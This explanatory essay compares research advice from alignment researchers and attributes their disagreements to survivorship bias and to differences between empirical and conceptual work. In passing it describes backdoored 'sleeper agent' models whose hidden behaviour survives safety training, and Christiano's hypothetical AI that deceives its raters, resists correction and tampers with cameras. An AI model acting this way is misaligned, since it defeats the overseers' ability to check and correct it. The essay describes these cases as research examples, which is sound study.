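# Why experienced alignment researchers give conflicting research advice

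## The guides and where they contradict each other

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, including future systems far more capable than today's. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, at nonprofit institutes and universities, or alone on grants. Since at least 2018, some of the more experienced ones have published guides for others on what to read, how to choose a problem, when to drop it and whose judgement to trust. Experienced researchers have given newcomers opposite advice on each of these points.

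### Two kinds of alignment research

Empirical alignment research draws its lessons mainly from experiments on existing AI models. Ethan Perez describes one example, the "sleeper agents" paper, in the interview *How I select alignment research projects* (2024). He and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took language models with hidden bad behaviour, applied the standard safety training methods, and found that the behaviour survived in some cases.

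Conceptual alignment research is the search for the right concepts, arguments or mathematics, often about systems that do not yet exist. A researcher might ask what it means for a mind to have values, or sketch a complete design for a safe AI and then look for the reason it must fail.

The two kinds of research differ most in how people can judge the quality of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) says that a lot of alignment research looks to him like normal science, and that humanity has a pretty good record of evaluating normal science. Conceptual work is checked mainly by other people thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak check. Some work is hard to classify, though. Perez says research on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it) may belong to the conceptually heavy kind, and the sleeper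 agents project came partly out of a week that his colleague Evan Hubinger spent just thinking about which flaw would be worth demonstrating.

Newcomers to either kind rely heavily on written advice, mostly because there aren't enough people to ask. Carlsmith says that alignment is a young field with few experts to give feedback, and that those experts disagree about which existing work is any good. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tells everyone who emails him for mentorship to apply to his stream of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers for several months. Anyone who doesn't get a place has to use what the mentors have written.

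Newcomers usually meet several mentors' advice at once. *Research & Careers in Safety*, from the MIT student group MAIA, lists six texts for the last week of the group's course. They include Paul Christiano's account of his research methodology, Perez on "bottom-up" research, Nanda on writing papers, and Jacob Steinhardt's essay on research as a series of decisions under uncertainty. For newcomers drawn to theory, *How can I do conceptual, mathematical, or philosophical work on AI alignment*, a page of answers for beginners, links to guides by at least four researchers.

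### Four guides

The oldest of the four most relevant guides is John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (November 2021), which is for people who want to set their own agenda and live on grants. ("Agency" here means the theory of what it takes for something to act in pursuit of goals.) Wentworth used his own career as an example. He had not gone to graduate school, quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, and got his first grant about a year later. When he wrote the guide, he was 29 and on course to make about $90,000 that year.

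Wentworth argues for independence because alignment is preparadigmatic, meaning it has no agreed concepts, methods or standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whom Wentworth quotes on optics before Newton, when each writer had to "build his field anew from its foundations". If nobody has yet found the right way to frame the problem, the field needs people who aren't committed to an existing agenda.

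Parts of Wentworth's guide are out of date. He described a main funder that complained of having too few good projects to fund, but that description is almost five years old and no longer a sound basis for planning a career. He maintained his position on how to do the research, at least over the following year. In May 2022, an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), introduced him as an independent researcher still working on his own agenda. That July, he wrote in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) that tackling the field's most important problems was probably the advice that mattered most "for marginal researchers right now".

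*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, which Perez published on 29 February 2024, addresses readers in a very different situation. They are his own collaborators, many of them junior, who run experiments on large language models under his supervision. Perez had about five years of research behind him by then, and when he judges a collaborator, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly. The guide now draws on a paper about jailbreaking that came out at the end of 2024, so he has revised it since. People were still linking to it in calls for applications and reading lists as late as June 2026. In the interview, which dates from around the time of the first version, he gives more qualified answers to some of the same questions.

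Neel Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) is about research in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand trained AI models by looking at their internal workings. He says he has supervised more than 20 papers. He divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it, and summarising the findings for other people, and he hopes this division will be useful in "any empirical science with short feedback loops". In his much longer programme for beginners, updated in September 2025, they spend at most a month learning the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before trying anything more ambitious.

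The fourth guide is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) He gives his credentials as "only that I tried to solve the hard problem for about one decade", along with some mentoring whose success he calls unknown. The guide is recent, since readers' comments on it already discussed GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Benson-Tilsen has done research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment. Like Wentworth, he calls the field pre-paradigm, but he means something starker, that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to go about finding a solution. Unusually for someone writing a guide, he doesn't especially recommend working on the problems it covers. He thinks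 that stopping research on AGI capabilities is more important and that increasing human intelligence is a better investment.

### Where the advice conflicts

| Question | One answer | The opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much should a newcomer read? | Perez, on reading papers: "Generally not very important" | Wentworth: "you'll probably need to read quite a bit of material" |
| How long should one stick with something? | Nanda: work in sprints of one to two weeks, and by default switch projects after each | Benson-Tilsen: stay with the fundamental questions "for however long it takes" |
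| Whose judgement should one trust? | Nanda: at first, "lean on a mentor for guidance"; later, learn to imitate the mentor's taste | Benson-Tilsen: "defer as little as possible" |
| How should one choose a problem? | Perez, on one of his two methods: notice that a technique seems to work, then "following my nose" | Wentworth: begin by asking for "the most important problems in your field" |

Nanda and Benson-Tilsen differ enormously on how long to persist, if one takes their numbers at face value. Nanda wants beginners to work in sprints of at most two weeks, hold a post-mortem after each one, and carry on only if the project looks really promising. Even within a sprint, Nanda thinks somebody who has gone two days without learning anything new should seriously consider doing something else. Benson-Tilsen, replying to a reader, reckons that he personally can sustain at most one serious inquiry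 at a time, and that each takes months or years. He also mentions the idea of paying newcomers to spend one to four years investigating alignment from scratch. He grants that this would be expensive for everyone involved, but calls it the obvious guess at how to test whether someone can contribute.

The guides disagree about how much newcomers should trust a mentor's judgment. Nanda suggests that before a meeting, the newcomer write down some questions for the mentor and predict each answer, then ask the questions and try to find out where any mismatch came from. Research taste normally takes months or years of one's own projects to develop, and a mentor's reactions are a much faster source of data. Perez recommends nearly the same thing, "building a strong mental model of what your mentor would say". Benson-Tilsen sees this as close to the central danger. He assumes that newcomers already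 defer on many questions without noticing, and that these unexamined, inherited assumptions will decide what they spend years on. So he asks mentors to keep their advice abstract, as a climbing coach might suggest trying a wider variety of moves without saying where to put a foot. He wants people to study what others have learned without also adopting their background conclusions.

The last row uses two more terms. Working forward (or "bottom-up") means starting from a promising technique or result and asking later what problem it serves. Working backward (or "top-down") means starting from the problem and deriving from it what to work on. Perez gives an example of working forward. He woke up with an idea for a question that might show whether a language model knows when somebody is testing it. He tried it on some models, got an interesting response, and only then saw how to make progress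 in that area. This can take just a couple of hours, so a researcher loses little time if the direction turns out not to matter.

Wentworth's version of working backward comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask chemists at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among people entering alignment is having no model of the main bottlenecks. Of the disagreements between people in the table, though, this one is the weakest, because Perez works in both directions and can't say which he does more. He also warns that a purely bottom-up approach will probably serve junior researchers less well unless they have a mentor to check the direction.

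### A test for real contradictions

That warning shows what the short quotations in the table leave out. Perez recommends one way of choosing problems to some people and not to others, and a reader who has only the quotation can't tell which group they are in. So it helps to write each piece of advice out in full:

> For person *P*, on task *T*, with goal *G*, at date *D*, do *A*.

Two pieces of advice contradict each other only if they recommend different acts (*A*) under the same conditions (*P*, *T*, *G* and *D*). If any condition differs, they only appear to contradict each other, and both advisers may be right.

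In practice, each piece of advice applies to a range of cases (Perez is writing for many different collaborators), so two pieces contradict each other only if some case falls within both ranges and a person in that case can't follow both. The advice on persistence arguably doesn't meet the second requirement, because Nanda's sprints apply to projects and Benson-Tilsen's dwelling applies to questions. A person could change projects every two weeks for ten years while pursuing the same question.

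Now take the first row, on reading, where the quotations look flatly incompatible.

| Condition | Perez | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Stated: his own collaborators, especially junior ones whose project a supervisor has already scoped | Stated: technically trained people who want to chart their own course, without a mentor or an employer |
| Task | Stated: highly experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability | Stated: finding new ways to frame the problems of alignment and agency |
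| Goal | Partly stated: to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible | Stated: to avoid strategies that have already failed, and to explain one's own ideas in terms that other researchers know |
| Date | Left out, apart from a remark that the newest models are "so unexplored" nowadays | Left out for reading; he ties only the remarks on funding and recruitment to the time of writing |

Perez and Wentworth can both be right because they are advising mostly different people on mostly different tasks. Perez's junior collaborator can skip most papers partly because someone else in the weekly meeting has read them, and partly because a quick experiment will often answer a question sooner than the literature would. Wentworth's independent researcher has no supervisor who has read the papers, and many of the questions can't be answered by a quick experiment.

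A beginner without a mentor who wants to run experiments on language models falls somewhere in between. Such readers are common, but Perez didn't write his guide with them in mind. Even for them, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Perez makes three exceptions to his verdict on papers. He recommends reading when starting a new project, to find out what others have already done; when a highly relevant paper comes out mid-project; and when working in an area with a lot of relevant earlier work, such as defending models against adversarial attacks. The first exception is nearly the same as Wentworth's reason for reading.

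Perez and Wentworth still differ on how much to read. Perez suggests running experiments if a day of looking turns up nothing relevant. Wentworth recommends at least skimming a whole list of posts and going deeper into those closest to one's plans, as part of a preparation that he guesses would take a few months for someone with his background.

The date of the advice probably matters too, though neither of them states it as a condition. Perez says in the interview that he used to spend a month reading and thinking before he chose a project, then decided that most of the literature wasn't relevant to his work, and by 2024 thought it depended on the topic. His interviewer, Mikita Balesni, suggested that part of the reason was that there was more empirical alignment work to build on than before, and Perez agreed. If they are right, "generally not very important" was better advice when there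 was less of this work than it is now.

Many advisers hedge, but a general disclaimer doesn't supply the missing conditions. Nanda warns that his account "may not generalise to you", and *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research*, a collection of tips from many researchers, says that none of the tips is a "hard rule". Both statements are surely true, but a reader learns from them only that *P* matters, not which *P* the advice fits. Perez's phrase "excluding interpretability" is far more useful, because a reader can check it against their own plans.

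The test doesn't resolve every contradiction. Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen write about much the same task for much the same person, someone independent and willing to work without a template. Wentworth expects this person to read a good deal, but Benson-Tilsen suggests reading some of the less mathematical writing on alignment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, and then "not reading very much more", because, he says, nobody has written down the understanding a newcomer needs. Their goals differ in part. Some of Wentworth's reading is meant to help the newcomer get understood and funded, while Benson-Tilsen says his guide isn't for people who mainly want a job.

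But Wentworth also wants people to read so that they learn which strategies have failed. Benson-Tilsen has the same goal but would have newcomers find the failures themselves, by breaking perhaps five proposals for safe AGI, then inventing one or two and breaking those too, along with some from the literature. The two guides were written several years apart, but neither author says the right amount of reading depends on the year.

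Disagreement also appeared in the comments under Wentworth's guide. One commenter, a 50-year-old independent alignment researcher, said they had never read the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky that Wentworth almost requires. The commenter advised newcomers to read broadly and beyond the forum. All three of these people were advising on the conceptual side of the field, so the difference between empirical and conceptual work can't explain their disagreement.

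## Survivorship bias among the people who give advice

Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen both do conceptual work, but they disagree about how much a newcomer should read. One possible explanation is that the amount makes little difference and successful people recommend whatever they happened to do.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from people who succeeded without seeing the people who did the same things and failed. In a research field, it could arise when many people with different habits try to get in and only a few succeed. Newcomers ask those few how they did it, because hardly anyone wants advice from people who gave up. The successful people describe what they did, and their readers (and often they themselves) mistake the description for an explanation.

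Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, illustrates survivorship bias by telling his students that all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky, 2004). Nobody concludes that brushing made them successful, because everyone knows that unsuccessful people do it too. Readers of research advice rarely know whether unsuccessful researchers had the same habits as successful ones.

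### How honest advisers come to contradict each other

Suppose that a habit, such as reading widely before starting, has no effect on success, and that a share *q* of newcomers have it. Because the habit has no effect, the same share *q* of successful people have it too. Now pick two successful people at random. The chance that one particular person has the habit and the other doesn't is *q*(1 − *q*), and the reverse case is equally likely, so the chance that they differ is

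> 2*q*(1 − *q*)

If 90% of newcomers have the habit, two advisers will contradict each other 18% of the time. If half have it, two advisers will contradict each other half the time, and four will all agree only one time in eight. So a newcomer who reads four guides should expect a contradiction on most questions of this kind, even if none of the answers matters.

Readers never hear from the people who failed, so they see each habit only in someone who succeeded. Success doesn't make the advisers differ here, though, since two people who failed would differ just as often.

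Advisers also have to choose which of their many habits to write about. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary population in which people with a certain feature do worse than people without it, though six of the 17 who succeed have the feature. A writer can easily pick five successful people, four of whom have the feature, and make it look like the secret of success. An adviser looking back over a whole career has at least as much freedom to choose.

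Habits that do matter cause a different problem. Take 1,000 newcomers who can choose between a supervised route and an independent one. (The numbers are purely illustrative.)

| Route | Newcomers | Success rate | Become advisers | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 900 | 10% | 90 | 810 |
| Independent | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |

The independent route is twice as good in this example. But if every successful person recommends their own route, readers meet 90 advisers for the supervised route and only 20 for the independent one. A reader who follows the majority will choose the worse route, though all 110 advisers have told the truth about what worked for them.

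To correct the mistake, the reader only needs to know how many people started on each route. Independent researchers make up 10% of the newcomers but 18% of the advisers, so they must have succeeded more often. Lifchits and colleagues prove that if a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, people with it succeed more often than people without it. They add that readers of success stories will rarely have either a representative sample or the population figure. Even with both, the higher success rate might only mean that better-prepared people chose to be independent, and 80 of the 100 people who chose that route still failed.

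### Why the most successful people may be the worst models

In the second example, success is a single threshold that people either reach or miss. Denrell's main argument is about habits that also make results more variable. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), a theoretical paper about companies, he argued that a risky practice can look beneficial among the survivors even if it has no relation to performance among all companies. Suppose cautious companies always end up in the middle, while risky ones end up either at the top or bankrupt. Anyone who studies the top companies will find only risk-takers, and the bankrupt companies will no longer be around to study.

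Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The presenter said these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and could win support for their projects even when most people were sceptical at first. Denrell thought that anyone who wanted to "fail spectacularly" would need the same characteristics, since someone who gives up early or can't persuade anybody will never waste much money.

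Denrell predicted that observers will overrate practices that concentrate resources on one thing compared with those that spread them, and uninformed practices compared with informed ones. Both predictions apply fairly directly to alignment research. Benson-Tilsen advises dwelling on the fundamental questions for as long as it takes, which concentrates a person's years on one bet, whereas Nanda's sprints spread them over many small ones. If a few people make a breakthrough after ten years on one question, they will recommend persistence in their guides, while those who spent ten years on a dead end probably won't write guides. The same bias applies to skipping the literature, which sometimes lets a person see a problem afresh and sometimes leads them to work for a year on an idea that somebody has already refuted.

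*Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) is a later study of how much the very best performers can teach. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, it simulated five million players who each played 50 rounds. A success in one round made success in the next more likely, and a failure made another failure more likely. Players differed in skill and in how strongly one round affected the next. Skill was highest among players with about 40 successes and fell as the number of successes rose further, so those who won all 50 rounds weren't the most skilled.

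A perfect score takes more than skill. A moderately skilled player with high dependency who happens to win early can go on winning almost automatically. A player with low dependency has to earn each success more or less separately, so 40 successes from that player are better evidence of skill than a perfect score.

Real careers can show the same pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) cites an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 were predicted to reach only about 40 to 45 with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single.

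Which successes mislead people seems to depend on the field. In an exploratory survey, Liu and Tsay asked academics in management and psychology about the impact of published papers. More citations sometimes went with fewer votes for impact among moderately highly cited papers, particularly in management, but not among the most cited. They grant that copying successful people can be sensible on balance, because successful people may be both luckier and better than the rest.

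Alignment research plausibly has some of this feedback. A grant gives a researcher time to write, the writing attracts readers, and having readers makes the next grant easier to get. It's hard to say how strong the effect is, and so whether the most prominent alignment researchers are worse models than the ones just below them. The effect is a reason to be suspicious of a famous researcher's habits, but it doesn't imply that an obscure researcher's habits are better.

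A similar worry applies to research taste, the judgement about which problems will turn out to matter. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) use a formal model to argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a huge hit, may be a poor forecaster. Someone who constantly makes wild predictions will call more of the rare hits than a careful forecaster, but will also be wrong a great many times. So a researcher who backed a neglected direction years before it became popular might have excellent taste or might have backed many neglected directions, and readers would need to see all of the researcher's bets to tell which.

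### What success stories do to readers

Survivorship bias wouldn't matter much if readers discounted success stories properly. Lifchits and colleagues tested whether they do, using the question of whether college graduates or dropouts are more likely to found a "unicorn", a startup worth more than a billion dollars. They recruited 1,650 people online and randomly assigned them to see five successful founders who had graduated, five who had dropped out, or no examples. Both sets of founders came from the same five companies, including Spotify, which has one founder who graduated and another who dropped out.

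The participants then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, and would win a dollar if the founder they chose had built a unicorn. Before betting, they answered questions that tested whether they understood how one-sided the examples were. The researchers excluded everyone who got these wrong or misunderstood the bet, which left 1,317 people.

| Examples shown | Share who bet on the graduate |
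|---|---|
| Graduates | 87% |
| None | 47% |
| Dropouts | 32% |

So true stories about the same five companies moved people's bets by 55 percentage points, even though they knew that somebody had picked the stories to fit. Most were also at least fairly confident, including 85% of those who saw graduates and 78% of those who saw dropouts. Many made up a matching causal story that nobody had suggested to them, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

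Two newcomers who happen to read different guides seem to be in much the same position. The result also suggests that an adviser's disclaimer does little good. Nanda's disclaimer, for example, is milder than what these participants had acknowledged a minute earlier.

I wouldn't assume the effect is as large for research careers. A one-dollar bet gives people little reason to look for opposing evidence, and Lifchits and colleagues concede that forcing a choice between two options may have inflated the effect.

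Someone choosing a research career can read several guides, ask around and try things out for a month, but the public record they work from is lopsided. *The Failure Gap* (2026) draws on a scan of 2.4 million news articles, plus social media and online reviews. In every domain, failure turned up less often than it actually happens. After reading glowing Amazon reviews of the painkiller Advil, people lowered their estimate of the chance that it wouldn't work from 30% to 7%, when the actual rate was 52%.

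### Who counts as successful in alignment

Nobody has solved alignment, so no research advice comes from someone who succeeded in that sense. The "survivors" in this field are researchers who got a job, a grant, a publication or an audience. Even a complete record of everyone who ever tried would therefore show only which habits lead to those outcomes, not which habits help solve alignment.

Whether those habits also help to solve the problem depends on how well employers and funders can recognise useful work, and researchers disagree about whose work is useful. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important problems tend to be "illegible", meaning roughly that other people have trouble seeing what the problem is or whether anyone is making progress on it. People who work on them are less likely to get funding, positions, mentorship or collaborators. If he is right, the field filters out many of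 the people whose habits a newcomer would most want to know about. But his view is convenient for anyone whose work has failed to impress funders, and a newcomer can't easily check it.

His own guide doesn't fit the usual account of survivorship bias well. He claims no success as a researcher or a mentor, so he isn't presenting himself as a success for readers to copy. Having an audience is also a form of selection, but his advice rests much more on his view of the problem than on his career.

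### Failures on record

The best correction would be to hear from people who tried and failed. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Some advice on independent research*, comes close to raising the bias directly. He had done about a year of independent research alongside his PhD, and says that he had a great experience but "not everyone does". He had also talked to many people considering the same route, some of them referred by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He considers independent research very high-variance, and says that some people excel at it while others "get nearly nothing out of it".

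Hobbhahn also describes what he guesses is the default outcome. Someone gets a grant for a plausible idea, makes some progress, and hits a bigger roadblock than expected. They narrow the project, find it's still too ambitious, and narrow it again to a small subquestion. When the grant runs out, they publish something unfinished, get some positive feedback for the effort, feel dissatisfied, and move on. Anyone looking at the public record would see a funded researcher, a published post and some friendly comments, so failures in this field may be hard to spot even when they leave a trace.

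A commenter under Hobbhahn's post describes their own partial failure. They tried to do something entirely original straight away, lacked the background to know what was new or difficult, got discouraged, and put off doing much more for a long time. They got something out of the attempt, but now think newcomers should probably expect to spend a while building skills. That conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that beginners start by inventing and breaking complete proposals for safe AGI. The account is useful, but it comes from someone who stayed interested enough to comment on research advice.

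Rejected grant applicants are harder to find than successful ones, and those who tell their story tend to have succeeded later. One independent researcher has described how the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, turned him down. His application then reached other people, and a different source offered him a grant a few months later. If nobody had forwarded it, he might have had the same ideas and habits but no reason to write about them.

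Adding failures to the sample can also mislead people. In the illustrative example with 1,000 newcomers, a reader who interviewed only failures would meet 810 people from the supervised route and 80 from the independent one, and might conclude that supervision is harmful. The reader needs the success rate for each habit. A training programme could measure this by asking all applicants about their habits at the start, then checking several years later what became of them, including those it rejected. Counting how many graduates found jobs in the field wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out both the habits and the rejected applicants.

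### What mentors see

One objection to the survivorship bias explanation is that many advisers have seen plenty of failure. A supervisor like Nanda watches projects stall, hypotheses fail and students waste weeks on something a simple check would have ruled out. Wentworth's remark about the most common mistake among newcomers is also an observation about other people, so it doesn't depend on generalising from his own career.

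This reply is good, and it probably holds best for warnings. Krakovsky reports Denrell's view that failures are worth attention if only because they show what doesn't work. A mentor who has seen the same mistake ruin five projects knows something that a successful researcher without students may not.

Seeing other people's projects may also make an adviser less attached to one method. Hobbhahn says projects vary too much for anyone to follow the same pattern every time. He thinks some should begin with code and others with background reading, and that the best strategy is often a messy back-and-forth between the two. His view is much easier to reconcile with Perez's and Wentworth's than theirs are with each other.

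Still, a mentor's sample is incomplete. Nanda's count of more than 20 supervised papers includes only projects that ended in a paper. The people who worked on them had passed some kind of selection, and a mentor doesn't see how the rejected applicants would have done. Mentors also teach their own methods. If all of Nanda's students work in short sprints, he can learn a lot about how to run a sprint but very little about whether they would have done better by staying with one question for three years.

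Each mentor also sees only a small number of projects. Suppose a mentor oversees 20, half by people with some habit and half by people without it, and the habit raises the chance of a good result from 50% to 70%, which would be a very large effect for a research habit. The people with the habit would still do no better than the others about 24% of the time. Two careful mentors could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same habit, even after years of paying attention.

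### Conflicts that follow the kind of research

The hardest fact for survivorship bias to explain is that many of the contradictions are between empirical and conceptual researchers. If the disputed habits made no difference, two empirical researchers should contradict each other about as often as an empirical researcher contradicts a conceptual one. With two advisers of each kind, and a habit that half of all researchers have, the two empirical advisers would agree with each other and disagree with both conceptual advisers only one time in eight.

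One such division could easily be a coincidence. But Nanda and Perez, who both supervise experiments, both recommend imitating a mentor's judgement and getting results quickly, while Benson-Tilsen gives nearly the opposite advice on both. Researchers who do similar work may have picked up habits from each other, which would make their advice more alike even if the habits were useless. Alternatively, experiments and conceptual work may reward different habits, in which case advisers on both sides could be right about their own kind of research.

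## Empirical and conceptual research reward different habits

Nanda and Perez can often find out within a day or two whether an idea works. Benson-Tilsen may need months, and even then he has to rely mostly on his own judgement and that of a few other people. This difference in how quickly they get answers could explain much of the conflicting advice. A researcher who can get an answer in an afternoon will probably learn more by trying things and dropping them quickly than by deliberating. When an answer takes half a year, it makes sense to spend a lot of time choosing what to try.

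### Answers within a day

The 70% that Perez gives to getting ideas to work quickly consists of 45 points for implementation speed and 25 for the ability to make things work. The remaining 30 points go to driving the direction of the project (20), communicating clearly (5), and a mixed category that includes being a good teammate (5). In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he describes a collaborator who does really well on speed as someone who tells him whether an idea worked the day after they discuss it, and who has too many results to fit into an hour-long weekly meeting.

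These weights partly reflect a division of labour. Perez says he weighs execution more heavily for junior collaborators because he is often setting the direction himself, so someone who works alone couldn't simply adopt the same weights. But he also thinks speed matters in this kind of research. There are usually many reasonable-sounding ideas to try, nobody can tell beforehand which will work, and the fifth or the twentieth may be the first that does. He thinks running many experiments often helps more than being smart or knowledgeable.

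When he wants to get a language model to do something, he tries methods in this order and skips a step only for a very strong reason:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window, rewriting the prompt to deal with the mistakes.
2. Add one to ten ideal examples to the prompt.
3. Find a set of labelled examples and put as many of them as possible into the prompt.
4. Sample many answers and let a classifier or another model pick the best one.
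5. Finetune the model, which means training it further on examples of the right behaviour.
6. Use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers.

Each step generally takes more time and resources than the one before. Reinforcement learning comes last because the experiments take longer, use more computing power and need more complicated code. If an idea is hopeless, a researcher who follows this order has a good chance of finding out from a few chat messages, before spending weeks on training.

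Perez bases his limit of about 16 hours for frequently run experiments on the length of the working day. The researcher starts a run in the evening, reads the results in the morning, and chooses and prepares the next experiment by that evening. To stay within the limit, he suggests using a smaller model or cutting the test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300. He thinks longer runs are almost never worth it. An experiment that takes three days allows at most ten rounds a month instead of thirty.

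### The most informative task first

Perez bases most of this advice on the rule "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate", from Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018). Steinhardt says he made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and he says other changes contributed too, so his reasoning supports the rule better than his results do.

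He starts with a project that has several parts, all of which must succeed. A researcher who does the easy parts first will have wasted that work if the hard part turns out to be impossible. Doing the hardest part first is often better, but it can also be a mistake, because a part may be hard only in the sense that it takes a long time. The order should depend on how likely each part is to fail and how long it takes to find out.

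Suppose task A takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while task B takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. If A comes first, there's a 10% chance that it fails and the researcher can skip the 2 hours on B, which saves 0.2 hours on average. If B comes first, there's a 35% chance of skipping the 12 hours on A, which saves 4.2 hours on average. So B should come first, even though it's more likely to fail.

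Write *p* for a task's chance of success and *T* for its length. The same comparison for any two tasks says to start with task 1 if (1 − *p*₁)*T*₂ is greater than (1 − *p*₂)*T*₁. Dividing both sides by *T*₁*T*₂ gives

> (1 − *p*₁)/*T*₁ > (1 − *p*₂)/*T*₂

In words, the researcher should start with the task that has the higher chance of failure per hour. This assumes that a failure shows up only at the end of a task. Steinhardt also covers the case where it can show up at any moment, at a constant rate λ. The chance of getting through the whole task is then e^(−λ*T*), and setting this equal to *p* gives

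> λ = ln(1/*p*)/*T*

For task B this is about 0.22 per hour, and for task A about 0.009, so B still comes first. Steinhardt made up his numbers and doesn't think anyone can estimate real ones so well. But in a case like this, the estimates could be badly wrong without changing the order.

He thinks researchers can do much better still by looking for a quick way to check whether a task is feasible before trying to complete it. For instance, before preparing an enormous dataset, they can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Perez uses chat messages as the same kind of check before a training run.

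Steinhardt's rule also applies to theory. He recommends that someone with a mathematical conjecture look for counterexamples or run a simulation before trying to prove it. An empirical researcher and a conceptual one can both follow the rule and still spend their days very differently, because one may learn fastest from an experiment and the other from an argument.

But running more experiments doesn't always mean learning more. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment gives little information by itself, since the researcher may have tried only 0.1% of the possible ways to implement the idea. A commenter under Perez's guide goes further, arguing that it's hard, perhaps impossible, to refute an abstract idea in deep learning, and that one failure teaches little that generalises. On this view, the point of speed is to try many approaches until one works. This reason for speed differs somewhat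 from Steinhardt's, but it also favours people who can test things quickly.

### Breaking proposals on paper

In Benson-Tilsen's Builder/Breaker routine, beginners propose complete designs for a safe AGI and then break them. He wants people to do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and counts it among the few most important pieces of advice in his guide.

He recommends complete designs because someone who works only on components won't learn about "shell games". He doesn't explain the term, but he is presumably worried that the hard part of the problem keeps moving to whichever component nobody is examining. For example, a researcher might design an AI that faithfully carries out any goal in its "goal module", but put off working out how to get the right goal into the module.

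When a design fails, Benson-Tilsen wants the researcher to draw a very wide conclusion. Someone who has studied a chess-playing AI and found it too simple to be relevant might conjecture that only something like a mind will teach us much about minds. They should then argue against the conjecture. He admits that such strong claims are much more likely to be wrong, but a correct one would rule out a whole class of ideas, which is valuable when each idea takes a long time to investigate.

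In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes a similar back-and-forth. He wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story that ends with the AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. So he alternated between thinking of a method that might work and a plausible story about how it fails.

In Christiano's first example, an AI predicts what its cameras would record if it took various actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks a plan whose video should get a high rating. In Christiano's failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan to acquire resources in ways they can't recognise, tampers with the cameras, and produces a fiction that looks better than any future it could bring about. Christiano didn't know whether or when this would happen, but he saw no contradiction between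 the story and what he knew about the world. That was enough for him to reject the method and look for a better one.

He also tests the stories by filling in details until he can tell whether they are coherent. One story involved an AI that simulated the physics of its surroundings in full detail, including the computer it was running on, which is impossible. This flaw briefly made the training method look safe again, but he then found a more complicated version of the story that didn't need the impossible simulation.

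Christiano thinks this way of working can be much faster than experimenting, because it's often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice. Conceptual researchers can sometimes refute an idea in an afternoon, but confirming one takes far longer, because if nobody can find a failure story, the method may be safe or people may not have thought of the right story yet. Even in the best case, Christiano expected to end up with convincing arguments and "some years of trying-and-failing" to break the method, followed by a huge amount of practical work. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Partly for that reason, he wanted both kinds of research to go on in parallel.

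Benson-Tilsen expects much less from experiments. He warns that people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will be "stumbling around hopelessly under the streetlight", like the man in the old joke who loses his keys in the dark and looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. In a comment under his guide, he compares solving alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of Ancient Greece, and most of today's leading alignment research to drawing nicer sketches of it with the naked eye.

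If Benson-Tilsen is right, an experiment can be quick, cheap and conclusive and still not help with the problem he cares about. Steinhardt's rule offers only limited protection against this, since a researcher can efficiently reduce uncertainty about a question that doesn't matter. Perez's guide doesn't settle the issue either, because he deliberately leaves out how to choose a project. But Benson-Tilsen's warning doesn't make thinking reliable, since a researcher can also spend years thinking about the right problem without making progress.

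### When it pays to think first

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the length of a test matters. Suppose a researcher tests one idea at a time and can tell whether it worked. Each idea has a 5% chance of working, which fits Perez's remark about the twentieth thing on the list, but 60 days of thought before the first test would raise the chance to 15% for every idea.

If each idea works with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* tests on average to get a success. With tests that take *t* days each, the expected time to a success is

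> without the thought: *t*/0.05 = 20*t*
>
> with the thought: 60 + *t*/0.15 ≈ 60 + 6.7*t*

| Length of one test | Without the thought | With the thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 days | 67 days |
| 90 days | 1,800 days | 660 days |

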